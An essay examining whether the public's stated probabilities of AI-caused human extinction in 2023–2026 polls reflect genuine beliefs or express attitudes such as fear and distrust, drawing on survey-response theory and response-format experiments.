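# Whether the public's probabilities of human extinction express beliefs or attitudes

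## What polls ask about extinction and what an answer could mean

Polls about human extinction ask people how likely it is that a threat such as nuclear war or artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity, or how much the prospect worries them. Journalists and campaigners quote the results as what the public believes. This assumes that respondents are making an estimate, but they may instead be using their answers to express fear of AI or anger at the companies that build it.

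In a widely quoted poll, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

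These labels are odd if the aim is to measure probability. "Almost certain" describes how likely something is, while "significant" and "moderate" at least partly describe how much a risk matters. People apply those two words to very different probabilities. A patient may well call a 2% chance of dying in surgery significant, but wouldn't say that of a 2% chance of rain. Both press reports also put the answers in terms of what AI "could" do. Someone can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and still think it probably won't.

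Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) turned an answer about risk into fear, and Landymore's headline turned it into terror. The respondents may have felt that way, but they did not tell the pollster so. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them tick as many words as they liked. 54% ticked "cautious" and 23% ticked "scared". September's news may have frightened more people since then, though a terrified majority would be a large change in under six months.

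### "How likely", "how concerned" and "what percentage"

The Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, two weeks after the Politico poll. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Concern depends on how bad an event would be as well as on how probable it is. A parent can be very concerned about a disease that strikes one child in fifty thousand. The difference between the 73% who were concerned in this poll and the 63% in the Politico poll therefore doesn't show that alarm had grown by ten points.

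In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely each of nine possible causes was to wipe out humanity, and how concerned they were that it would. For AI, 44% thought this at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God, the figures were 62% and 42%. More people thought an act of God likely, but slightly fewer were concerned about it, so the concern question does not simply measure perceived likelihood. Some believers may expect such an end without dreading it, but YouGov did not ask about this.

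Small changes of wording matter within the concern question too. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and in the spring 2026 poll 45% were. Quinnipiac's 73% is far above both. Its wording is softer, since many things could potentially threaten survival without ending it. YouGov's respondents could also choose "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. The news had also changed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, then publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. This happened days before the Politico poll. The published figures don't show how much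 of the gap each of these explains.

Other polls in September 2026 asked different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, an outcome far less severe than extinction. In Britain, YouGov (10 September 2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described an earlier American poll that used the word "likely". In late May and early June, 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled said that humanity would likely go extinct because of AI. That is less than half of Politico's 63%, though it falls between the 17% who chose "almost certain" and the 37% who chose that or "significant".

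Party differences also vary with the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to say "almost certain". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap when it asked how serious the risks of AI were: 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said very serious. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about the end of humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now. The polls group people differently, by vote, party or ideology, and the seriousness question covered AI risks of every kind, so they do not establish that political loyalty affects answers more when a question is closer to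 feeling. Liberals may have become more concerned because they took the warnings as evidence, or because they noticed that Trump plays the danger down.

None of these questions asks for a number. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 people recruited online for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and used their answers to estimate how all US adults would respond. It estimated that the most common answer would be about 1% and that 13% of adults would say there was no chance. The estimated median was 15% and the mean was 26%.

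Suppose five people answer 1%, 1%, 15%, 30% and 83%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15%, and the mean is 26%. If the person who said 83% had said 33%, the mean would drop to 16% and the median would not change. The distribution is skewed, meaning that most answers are near one end and a few far from it pull the mean towards them. The Rethink Priorities survey shows the same pattern, so a newspaper could truthfully report from it that Americans put the chance of extinction at 1%, 15% or 26%.

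The same organisation's previous survey used a scale of words instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". That is hard to reconcile with a median of 15% unless many people consider a 15% chance "not at all likely". The June respondents did not seem very frightened either. An estimated 68% of adults would say they worried at most a little, in daily life, about AI's negative effects.

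### One answer, four readings

A subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence that something will happen, on a scale from 0% to 100%. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as AI or the companies that build it. An attitude is not itself a judgment of how likely anything is, so a person can detest a company and still think its product is harmless.

If a woman tells a pollster that AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, she might mean at least four things.

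The respondent may hold a settled belief. She has thought about extinction before, perhaps read some of the arguments, and arrived at a probability of about one in five. The figure can be imprecise or poorly founded, as long as she had it before the interviewer called and it informs what she thinks about other things.

The respondent may instead make an estimate on the spot, having never considered the question before. She recalls a film, a chatbot that gave her foolish advice and a news story about a resignation, and 20% seems about right. She is sincere, and for a moment 20% is her subjective probability, but a different news story that morning might have made it 5% or 40%. There is some reason to think that many respondents have given the subject little thought beforehand. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group that tracks public awareness, asked 300 people to list three events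 that could cause human extinction within a century. The question didn't mention AI, and only 24% named AI or something like it. The other 76% might still have rated AI as a danger if asked about it directly.

On another reading, she is expressing a feeling as a number. She dislikes where AI is going and uses the percentage scale as she would use a scale from "fine" to "awful", with 20% as a fairly strong complaint. She isn't lying, and she may not notice that she has answered a different question from the one she heard. But she hasn't estimated a probability, so it makes no sense to ask whether 20% is too high.

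Finally, she may be knowingly exaggerating. She says 20% because she wants politicians to act, or because people on her side say it, but if pressed she would say about 1%. She does have a subjective probability, but she didn't report it. Similarly, an AI enthusiast who thinks the chance is 5% but says zero is knowingly understating it. In the Politico poll, respondents judged whether heads of AI companies who warn of human extinction are sincere. About half thought they genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

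The readings can blend within one person, and any national sample probably contains all four. The dispute is over how much of each it contains.

A correlation between distrust of AI companies and higher estimates of extinction risk would not prove that the estimates express distrust. How careful the companies are affects whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a person who thinks them reckless has a reason to give a higher estimate. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of them may give a high number to express that distrust, while others may give one because they think untrustworthy leaders make a catastrophe more likely. Both would produce the same correlation, so it takes an experiment or a follow-up to separate them.

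### Why it matters to anyone who quotes the figure

People often compare the public with experts, but the result depends on which averages they use. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 655 whose version of the question specified the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%, so the experts' answers are skewed too. The American public's mean is five times the experts' median, but the ratio is three between the medians and less than two between the means. The events also differ, since the researchers' question included disempowerment and the Rethink Priorities question covered only extinction.

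*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event began, compared with 16.2% among researchers who had answered a similar question with no time limit. Possible explanations include the audience having chosen to attend, the use of ranges instead of a blank to fill in, an added word in the question and more than two years of progress in AI. These differences in who answered, when and how don't settle whether an audience member who ticked 40–60% and a researcher who typed 5 were doing the same kind of thing. If one was estimating and the other was sounding an alarm, no correction for wording will make their answers comparable. The same doubt applies to experts' answers. Axios points out that a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while outsiders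 hear a safety warning of a kind they would never accept from an airline.

Whether these answers express beliefs or attitudes matters even more when someone uses them in a calculation. Economists now build extinction probabilities into models of growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, sets out scenarios that fit the experts' guesses. Its updated text cites an estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points of that coming from AI. If a safety rule removed a tenth of the risk from AI, it would cut the chance of extinction by 2.6 percentage points using the public's mean estimate of 26%, but by only 0.1 points using 1%, the most common answer in the same survey. A government weighing the rule's cost against its benefit would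 therefore get a benefit 26 times as large from the mean as from the most common answer, and a tail of very high answers raises the mean considerably. The mean belongs in the calculation if the people who gave those high answers believe them, but not if they are venting or exaggerating on purpose.

Even if a poll answer expresses an attitude, a legislator has good reason to care that voters are frightened or feel that nobody is in charge. Attitudes may need a different remedy from beliefs, though. Better evidence that AI systems are safe should lower an honest estimate of the risk, but it may do nothing for people who object to who owns the systems.

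### What each reading predicts

The four readings imply different results when a researcher varies how people are questioned. The researcher can ask for odds or words instead of a percentage, ask about ten years and then a hundred, question the same person again months later, pay for accuracy, or ask the person to back a costly policy. Several of the expected results are the same under more than one reading, so no single test can distinguish all four. For example, a stable answer fits both a settled belief and a lasting dislike. The table gives the results one would expect if a reading were true of most respondents and nothing else affected their answers.

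| If "20%" is… | Response format changes | Time horizon lengthens | Same person asked months later | Accuracy earns a reward | Policy question follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a settled belief | Answers roughly agree across formats | Number rises, by a sensible amount | About the same, unless she has learned something | Little change | Higher numbers go with more support, even among people who feel alike about AI |
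| an estimate made up on the spot | Number moves with the options and examples on offer | Number rises little unless she sees both horizons together | Number scatters up and down | More thought, but no steady shift in one direction | Weak link |
| a feeling put as a number | Number drops if she can voice the feeling elsewhere first | Hardly any change | Follows her mood about AI | Some drop, if the reward makes her stop and estimate | Strong link, which fades among people who feel alike about AI |
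| a knowing exaggeration | Number drops if she can make her point elsewhere | High at any horizon | Steady while her loyalties are | Clear drop towards what she privately thinks | Support for whatever sends the same message, less so if she must pay |

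## Theories of how people produce a survey answer

Each of the four readings of "20%" draws on a theory of how people get from a question to an answer. These theories come from work on football bets, public policy and drowning birds, so applying any of them to extinction is an extrapolation.

### A belief as a readiness to act

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because people take their firmest beliefs for granted and feel almost nothing about them. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, gives the example of eating a slice of bread with complete confidence that it won't poison him and no feeling on the matter. On Ramsey's view, a person can dread extinction while hardly believing it will happen, or calmly expect it.

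Bruno de Finetti developed much the same theory independently in Italy. In *On the Probability Concept*, De Finetti (1933) wrote that people use probabilities to control their actions. He gave the example of a budget for a factory that builds a car in an hour for 30 lire and sells it for 100,000. Anyone can draw up such a budget with faultless arithmetic, but no reader would go into the car business because of it. The percentage a respondent gives a pollster may likewise be a number they would never base a plan on.

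Both men proposed using bets to find out what a person really expects. In the version Gillies describes, a psychologist asks a man to name a number *q* between 0 and 1, and only then chooses a stake *S*. He pays her *qS* and receives *S* if the event happens. She may also choose a negative stake, in which case she pays him first and he owes her if the event happens. If his true degree of belief is *p*, he expects to gain (*p* − *q*)*S*, which is zero whatever the stake if he names *q* = *p*. Suppose he thinks the chance is 5% but says 20% to make a point. If she sets the stake at £10, he pays £2 for a ticket he values at 50p. If he had understated his belief, she could have chosen a negative stake, and he would again expect to lose. Because he must name *q* before he knows which way she will bet, he is safest giving his true degree of belief.

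A pollster makes no such bet, so on this theory a stated 20% is only a sign, possibly a misleading one, of the respondent's readiness to act. According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti saw betting as a way to measure a belief rather than define it, and came to worry that someone facing a bookmaker has reasons to hide what he thinks. He later preferred a scoring rule, which rates a stated probability against what happens and needs no opponent. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. If he was right, a respondent's "20%" would describe a pattern in her choices, and she need not be able to find that number in her mind.

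De Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify, which makes extinction an awkward case. Berkovitz raises a much more general difficulty, which is that a person may never have thought about an event until somebody offers a bet on it, and the offer then prompts the reasoning that produces the number. So even an honest bet may reveal a belief that the person has only just formed.

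### An average of whatever comes to mind

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people receive messages about public affairs, accept some of them, and answer a question by sampling from the accepted items in memory, which he called considerations. In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski divided the process of answering into understanding the question, retrieving relevant material, combining it into a judgment, and fitting that judgment to the available options. They too suggested that people answer attitude questions by averaging the considerations they retrieve.

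In their 2025 draft *How We Do Things with Surveys*, the political scientists Neblo, Minozzi and Green compare the respondent described by Tourangeau and his co-authors to a vending machine, which delivers the item that matches the code. This comparison suits a question about someone's age, but it is somewhat unfair to their book, which also describes sampling. Zaller's respondent is more like an arcade claw machine, where the prize depends on what is in the heap and where the claw lands.

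Suppose a woman remembers five things about AI and extinction, each of which would suggest a probability on its own. A film about murderous robots suggests 40%, and so does a scientist's warning. Her brother's remark that governments always step in suggests 10%, as does a chatbot that gave her foolish advice. The millennium bug, which did little harm, suggests 0%. In the few seconds she has to answer, she recalls three of the five and averages them. If she recalls the film, the warning and the chatbot, she says 30%. If she recalls her brother's remark, the chatbot and the millennium bug, she says 7%. Over many interviews her answers would average 20%, although she has never concluded that the chance is 20%.

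One morning she reads that a researcher has resigned from an AI company because of the danger, and the story suggests 70% to her. If a pollster calls that day, she will recall the story and two of the older considerations, and her answer will average 37%. A year later, the story is one of six things she might recall, and her answer averages 28%. Half of the rise has gone, though she never decided that the story was wrong. The Politico poll began within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, so many respondents may have just read about it when they answered.

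Zaller's theory explains why people's answers are unstable, but it doesn't settle whether they are beliefs or attitudes, because the considerations people draw on mix information with feeling. Someone who recalls three pieces of evidence and someone who recalls three reasons to loathe technology billionaires are both sampling and averaging considerations. The theory also covers nonattitudes, Philip Converse's term for answers given without any prior view, as cases where the respondent recalls almost no considerations.

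### A feeling on an unfamiliar scale

The argument that a precise-looking number can express a feeling comes mainly from research on money. Economists who want to value a public good, such as a clean lake, sometimes ask people how much they would pay for it. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argued that the dollar figures people give are one way of expressing how strongly they feel about the lake, rather than prices.

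If this is right, different questions about the same issues should produce similar rankings. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum and 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Each visitor either named a payment or rated one of three things: the issue's importance, their political support for acting on it, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The ranking by average payment correlated at between 0.76 and 0.84 with the other three rankings. This is close to the highest correlation that could be expected, since the estimated reliability of the payment ranking was only 0.87. In a similar study, 899 adults eligible for jury service judged companies whose products had injured people. The ranking of 28 cases by punitive damages in dollars correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by outrage.

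Kahneman and colleagues express the idea as an equation, *X* = *A* + *S* + *e*, where *X* is the answer, *A* is a feeling that shapes every response to the issue, *S* is a component specific to the question, and *e* is an error. In the jury study, *S* was small but sensible. People awarded more dollars against a large company than against a small one, yet the company's size had no effect on their outrage.

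Their best-known evidence is that the amount people say they would pay for a good depends little on its quantity. William Desvousges and his co-authors asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The mean was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to people picturing one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and responding to that picture, which is the same however many birds there are. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the stated payment only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

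People also lack a standard for turning feeling into dollars. When psychologists ask volunteers to rate the loudness of tones, they often fix one value first, called a modulus. For example, they might tell volunteers to call a certain tone 10. Without a modulus, each listener invents a scale, and the answers differ widely between people who presumably hear the same thing. Dollar answers vary in the same way. In the study of 37 issues, differences between the issues accounted for only 4% of the variation in dollar answers, compared with 8% to 16% of the variation in the study's ratings.

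A question about the percentage chance of extinction has no modulus either. Suppose two women feel exactly alike about three threats. Nuclear war alarms them twice as much as AI, and AI alarms them four times as much as an asteroid. One writes 40%, 20% and 5%, and the other writes 4%, 2% and 0.5%. A journalist would report a tenfold disagreement about AI and an average of 11%. If their answers express alarm, the women differ only in how they use the scale, and the average describes neither of them, though their ranking of the threats is still useful. If they are instead estimating probabilities, the tenfold disagreement is real, and they could make a bet on it that both thought favourable.

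The analogy with dollars has limits. Humanity will either survive the century or not, whereas a falcon has no correct price. People also have good reason to fear what they think likely, so a high correlation between percentages and fear across a list of threats would prove less than the correlation between payments and importance. And a single feeling can't explain why more of YouGov's 2023 respondents called an act of God likely than called AI likely, but fewer were concerned about it. *S* is therefore not negligible, at least for that pair.

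People's answers shift towards a suggested number both when they say what they would pay for something and when they estimate a fact. When researchers first asked whether saving 50,000 seabirds a year was worth $5, people went on to offer $20.30 on average. When the researchers first mentioned $400, the average was $143.12. In the same experiment, the average estimate of the height of California's tallest redwood rose from 282 feet to 844 feet when the suggested height rose from 180 feet to 1,200. Since an estimate of a tree's height doesn't express an attitude, a shift towards a suggested number shows only that people are unsure what number to give, whether they are reporting a feeling or guessing at a fact.

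### Feeling as a source of belief

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people judge how risky something is by how good or bad it feels, which they called the affect heuristic. Risky technologies often bring large benefits, since otherwise people wouldn't put up with them, but people tend to rate the technologies they see as riskier as less beneficial. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, rates its benefits high and its risks low.

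Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two co-authors published experiments on this in 2000. When participants had to answer quickly, their ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly inversely related, as one would expect if people were relying on feeling instead of analysis. In another experiment, people who read that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their rating of its risks, though they had read nothing about those risks. In the same way, someone who saves an hour a day by using a chatbot could lower her estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity.

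On the first account, a man who dislikes AI and therefore thinks extinction fairly likely has a belief, though a poorly founded one, and he may vote and plan accordingly. On Kahneman and colleagues' account, he may have no estimate at all, and his percentage may only express his dislike. Both accounts predict that people who dislike AI will give higher numbers. Someone using the numbers in a cost-benefit calculation could try to correct a biased estimate, but couldn't do so if the answer only expressed dislike.

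### Answering another question, or doing something else

David Gal and Derek Rucker (2011) described a diner who has had terrible food and excellent service. If the restaurant asks only about the service, the diner may call it terrible because no other question offers a chance to complain about the food. Gal and Rucker call this response substitution. The diner has an opinion of the service but answers with a more pressing one about the food. If the restaurant asks about the food first, the diner rates the service more honestly.

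A poll that asks about extinction but not about jobs, deepfakes or the people who run AI companies gives respondents only the extinction question in which to express their wider views of AI. An older experiment suggests that people readily use a question this way. In a telephone survey, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a policy proposal so obscure that few if any could have known of it. A fair number answered by expressing their view of the broader issue they thought it concerned. Their answers were not random, but they were weak evidence of opinions about the proposal itself.

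To test whether people's extinction numbers express their attitudes toward AI companies, researchers can let them rate the companies first and see whether the numbers fall. A fall could have another cause, though. Tourangeau and his co-authors observed that when a survey asks people how happy they are and then how satisfied they are, respondents assume the second question must mean something different. People who have just rated the companies might similarly infer that the extinction question is about the technology alone, and leave out the companies' conduct even if they had thought it relevant. On the sampling theory, the earlier question could instead raise the numbers by bringing reckless companies to mind. The two effects might also cancel out, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the earlier question had no effect.

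Neblo, Minozzi and Green take the idea of an alternative purpose furthest. They borrow from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to promise, greet, warn and insult as well as to describe. Austin distinguished the physical act of speaking (locution) from what the speaker intends by it (illocution) and the effect it has (perlocution). In a poll, the locution might be a tick beside "20%", the illocution a warning to politicians, and the perlocution a headline about a frightened public. On this view, a survey is a conversation in which the researcher chooses the questions and the permitted answers, but respondents still decide how to use them.

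Their most persuasive example is a woman who crashes on her way to vote and never casts a ballot. If she tells a survey that she voted, her answer is false. Yet researchers often ask about voting to find out how civic-minded people are, and her false answer is more informative about that than a true one would be. In some of their other cases, respondents give absurd answers for fun, or because they think a ridiculous question deserves one. Some people may find a question about robots wiping out humanity ridiculous.

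One objection is that most people click through surveys without any strategy. Neblo and colleagues reply that speech acts don't require one, since nobody plans to perform a greeting before saying hello. This is fair, but the theory can fit almost any result until someone specifies which act respondents are performing. To find out, they suggest that a pollster could promise some respondents complete privacy and tell others that elected representatives will see the totals, or could ask people afterwards whether they were reporting a view or trying to accomplish something else. If respondents gave higher probabilities of extinction when told that representatives would see the totals, that would be good evidence that they were issuing a warning. The draft reports no such experiment on extinction, and Neblo and colleagues accept that reporting what is in one's mind is almost certainly the most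 important thing respondents do in a survey.

### Belief and attitude in the same person

Two philosophers give reasons to doubt that each respondent has either a belief or an attitude, and that a good enough method would reveal which.

Hannon, in *Disagreement or Badmouthing?*, argues that much apparent disagreement over political facts is a way of praising one's own side or insulting the other. He cites a survey that showed nearly 700 Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which had more people. Trump's supporters were seven times as likely as Hillary Clinton's to choose the photograph with the smaller crowd. Those who chose it could presumably see which crowd was larger, so their answer expressed loyalty rather than belief. Researchers call this misreporting. Hannon allows that some respondents instead don't know the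 answer and pick the one that suits their side as a best guess. Researchers call reasoning that sincerely arrives at a convenient conclusion congenial inference. He doesn't claim that political disagreement is mostly insincere.

The photographs work as evidence because everyone can see the right answer, whereas the chance of extinction can't be checked by looking. Some AI researchers give high figures themselves, so nobody can tell from an answer of 60% alone that the respondent doesn't mean it.

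In "In-Between Believing" (2001), Eric Schwitzgebel questions whether there must be a fact about what someone believes. On his account, believing something means being disposed to say it, act on it, draw conclusions from it and feel surprised if it turns out false. People often have some of these dispositions without the rest, and then neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right. For example, a woman might sincerely say there is a 20% chance that AI will end humanity by 2100 and feel dread when she reads about it, yet pay into a pension that she will draw in the 2060s and never let the subject influence her vote. Ramsey would look mainly at the pension. Schwitzgebel would also count her statement and her dread, and would decline to assign her a single probability.

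This plausibly describes many people, but it doesn't justify every use of the 20%. A campaigner can use it to predict what voters will say when a politician raises the subject. But an economist who multiplies it by the value of the future needs the probability the woman uses when she makes trade-offs, which may be far lower or may not exist.

### Which models a test can tell apart

Interviewing the same person repeatedly can distinguish a settled belief from an average of whatever considerations come to mind, but only if her answers vary. Steady answers fit both explanations, because someone whose considerations all point to about 20% will say 20% whichever ones she recalls.

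Changing the time horizon is a similarly one-sided test. If separate groups give much the same figure for ten years and for a hundred, they might be expressing dread, or they might be estimating badly. Kahneman and colleagues trace people's neglect of quantity to a habit that also distorts sincere judgments of probability. For example, people guess someone's profession from a character sketch and ignore how common each profession is. Asking the same person about both horizons doesn't help much either, because in Kahneman and colleagues' experiments people responded to quantity once they saw it vary, even when rating the importance of a problem.

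Response substitution and the affect heuristic are easier to separate. Substitution predicts that people will give a lower probability of extinction if they rate AI companies first. The affect heuristic does not, because a person whose dislike of AI has shaped her actual estimate has no reason to lower it, and a reminder of the companies may well raise it. Changing who will see the answer helps to separate deliberate warning from both, since a person who answers the wrong question without noticing, or who lets a feeling guide her estimate, should give the same number whoever reads it.

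An estimate made with the affect heuristic is much harder to distinguish from a percentage that only expresses a feeling, because both numbers depend on the feeling. Paying respondents for accuracy might lower both, since it makes people think harder and so may weaken the influence of feeling on a sincere estimate. The affect heuristic and the sampling theory may be impossible to separate with any of these tests. If considerations already carry feelings, a frightened person who samples her memory will give the same answers as one who consults her fear, and will change them for the same reasons.

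## Experiments that change the response format

Someone with a settled view of the chance of extinction should give roughly the same answer in percentages, odds or words. Surveys that switched between these formats got very different answers, in one case from the same people.

### The same people in percentages and in odds

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

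The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Answering in percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians for any cause of 1% among the superforecasters and 6% among the experts. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead author recalled wondering whether the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet.

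The institute then surveyed the same graduates again, using a different response format. It showed them ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of extinction by 2100 as "1 in X".

| Median answer | In percentages | In odds | Size of the fall |
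|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| Any cause divided by AI | 2.5 | 2 | |

During the tournament, months of argument halved the AI experts' median for extinction from AI, from 6% to 3%. A new response format divided the graduates' figure by 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. With eight billion people alive, a safety rule that removed a tenth of the risk from AI would save, on average, 16 million lives if the risk is 2% and about 27 if it is 1 in 30 million.

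The ratio between the two medians hardly changed. AI made up 40% of the total risk in percentages and 50% in odds. However, the median answers to two questions can come from different people. For example, three graduates might put the total risk at 2%, 5% and 40%, and the risk from AI at 2%, 0.5% and 4% respectively. The median risk from AI is then 40% of the median total, but AI's share of each person's own total is 100%, 10% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public data package, includes the survey responses in three parts. If these link each person's answers across the two forms, anyone can check whether individuals kept their ratios.

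The graduates also said in which year humanity would die out. Their median answer was 2500, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. If this means that extinction is as likely as not by 2500, and the risk is the same every year, the chance by 2100 is about 11%, roughly twice the 5% they gave in percentages. By the same reasoning, their answer in odds, 1 in 15 million by 2100, would give humanity an even chance of lasting another 800 million years. So the answers in years and percentages are fairly close, and the answer in odds is far from both.

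I would be wrong to treat that as a vote of two formats against one, though.

A reader of Williams's post suggested that people had imagined a disaster and named a year for it. The graduates also gave a median of only 9 billion for the number of people yet to be born. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born by about 2092, four centuries before the date the graduates gave for extinction. Some of them may have thought the question was about how many people would be alive at once.

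### Odds or examples

The second form introduced both odds and a list of rare events, and readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which had lowered the answers. One thought it was mainly the odds, because people usually see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see odds in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. Another reader expected the list of rare events to matter more, and offered a small bet on it.

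Research on how people react to risks partly supports the first reader. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a "5% chance" as less likely or less risky than "1 in 20". A person who wants a number that feels tiny would then have to give a lower probability as odds than as a percentage. But the difference in how 5% and 1 in 20 feel is far smaller than a 750,000-fold change.

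Karger's interview gives some support to the second reader's view. His team later gave members of the public a list without the rarest examples, and several of them chose the lowest number on it, so the list limited how low their answers could go. Karger wasn't sure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or were only trying to say that the risk was very low.

Being asked twice could also have lowered the answers. A graduate who says 5% and then gets the same question again with a list of freak accidents may take this as a hint that 5% was too high. A group that answered in percentages both times would help to show how much of the fall came from being asked twice.

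The second reader proposed an experiment to separate the effect of answering in odds from the effect of the examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common ones.

| Group | If the examples lowered the answers | If the odds lowered the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, with rare examples such as 0.0003% for death by lightning | Far below 1% | A few per cent |
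| Odds, with common examples such as 1 in 6 for one face of a die | Near 1 in 20 | 1 in many thousands or millions |

Even if the examples are responsible, they may have helped people rather than misled them. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she could reason that stings kill more people than lightning does. Nobody has comparable statistics for extinction, so a respondent can learn from a list of accidents what 1 in 300,000 means, but not whether extinction is more or less likely than that.

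An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the experts, who mostly had views beforehand, and among the superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. The first reader replied that even a thousandfold drop would make a massive difference. At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried the second form on either group. Some experts already use very small numbers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows AI experts' answers for the next five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

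*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites the 750,000-fold change as a reason to scrutinize the wording of the institute's newer expert survey. The suspicion is fair, but the change occurred among graduates who may never have considered the question before, so it can't be used to estimate how far the experts' answers would move.

### From words to percentages

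The two polls that Rethink Priorities ran in 2023 allow a rougher comparison, between different people. In April, Rethink Priorities gave 2,444 US adults a scale of words that started at "not at all likely", with a separate question about worry. In June, it asked for a percentage instead of words. Both samples came from Prolific.

Much of the contrast between the 66% who said "not at all likely" in April and the median of 15% in June may come from the time horizon. The 66% were answering about the next 10 years, while the June question ran to 2100. When asked in April about the next 50 years, 46% said "not at all likely" and 22% said at least "moderately likely", so the median answer was "only slightly likely", compared with 15% in June.

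People do give numbers this high for a slight chance. Karger recounts an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about whether AI would cause extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant there was no chance, she said it was not zero, maybe 15%.

The lowest verbal and numerical answers also match only loosely. In June an estimated 13% of adults would have said exactly zero, far fewer than the 46% who chose "not at all likely" for the next 50 years. Unless opinion shifted a great deal in under two months, or the extra decades made a large difference, many people who would call extinction "not at all likely" would also give it a percentage above zero.

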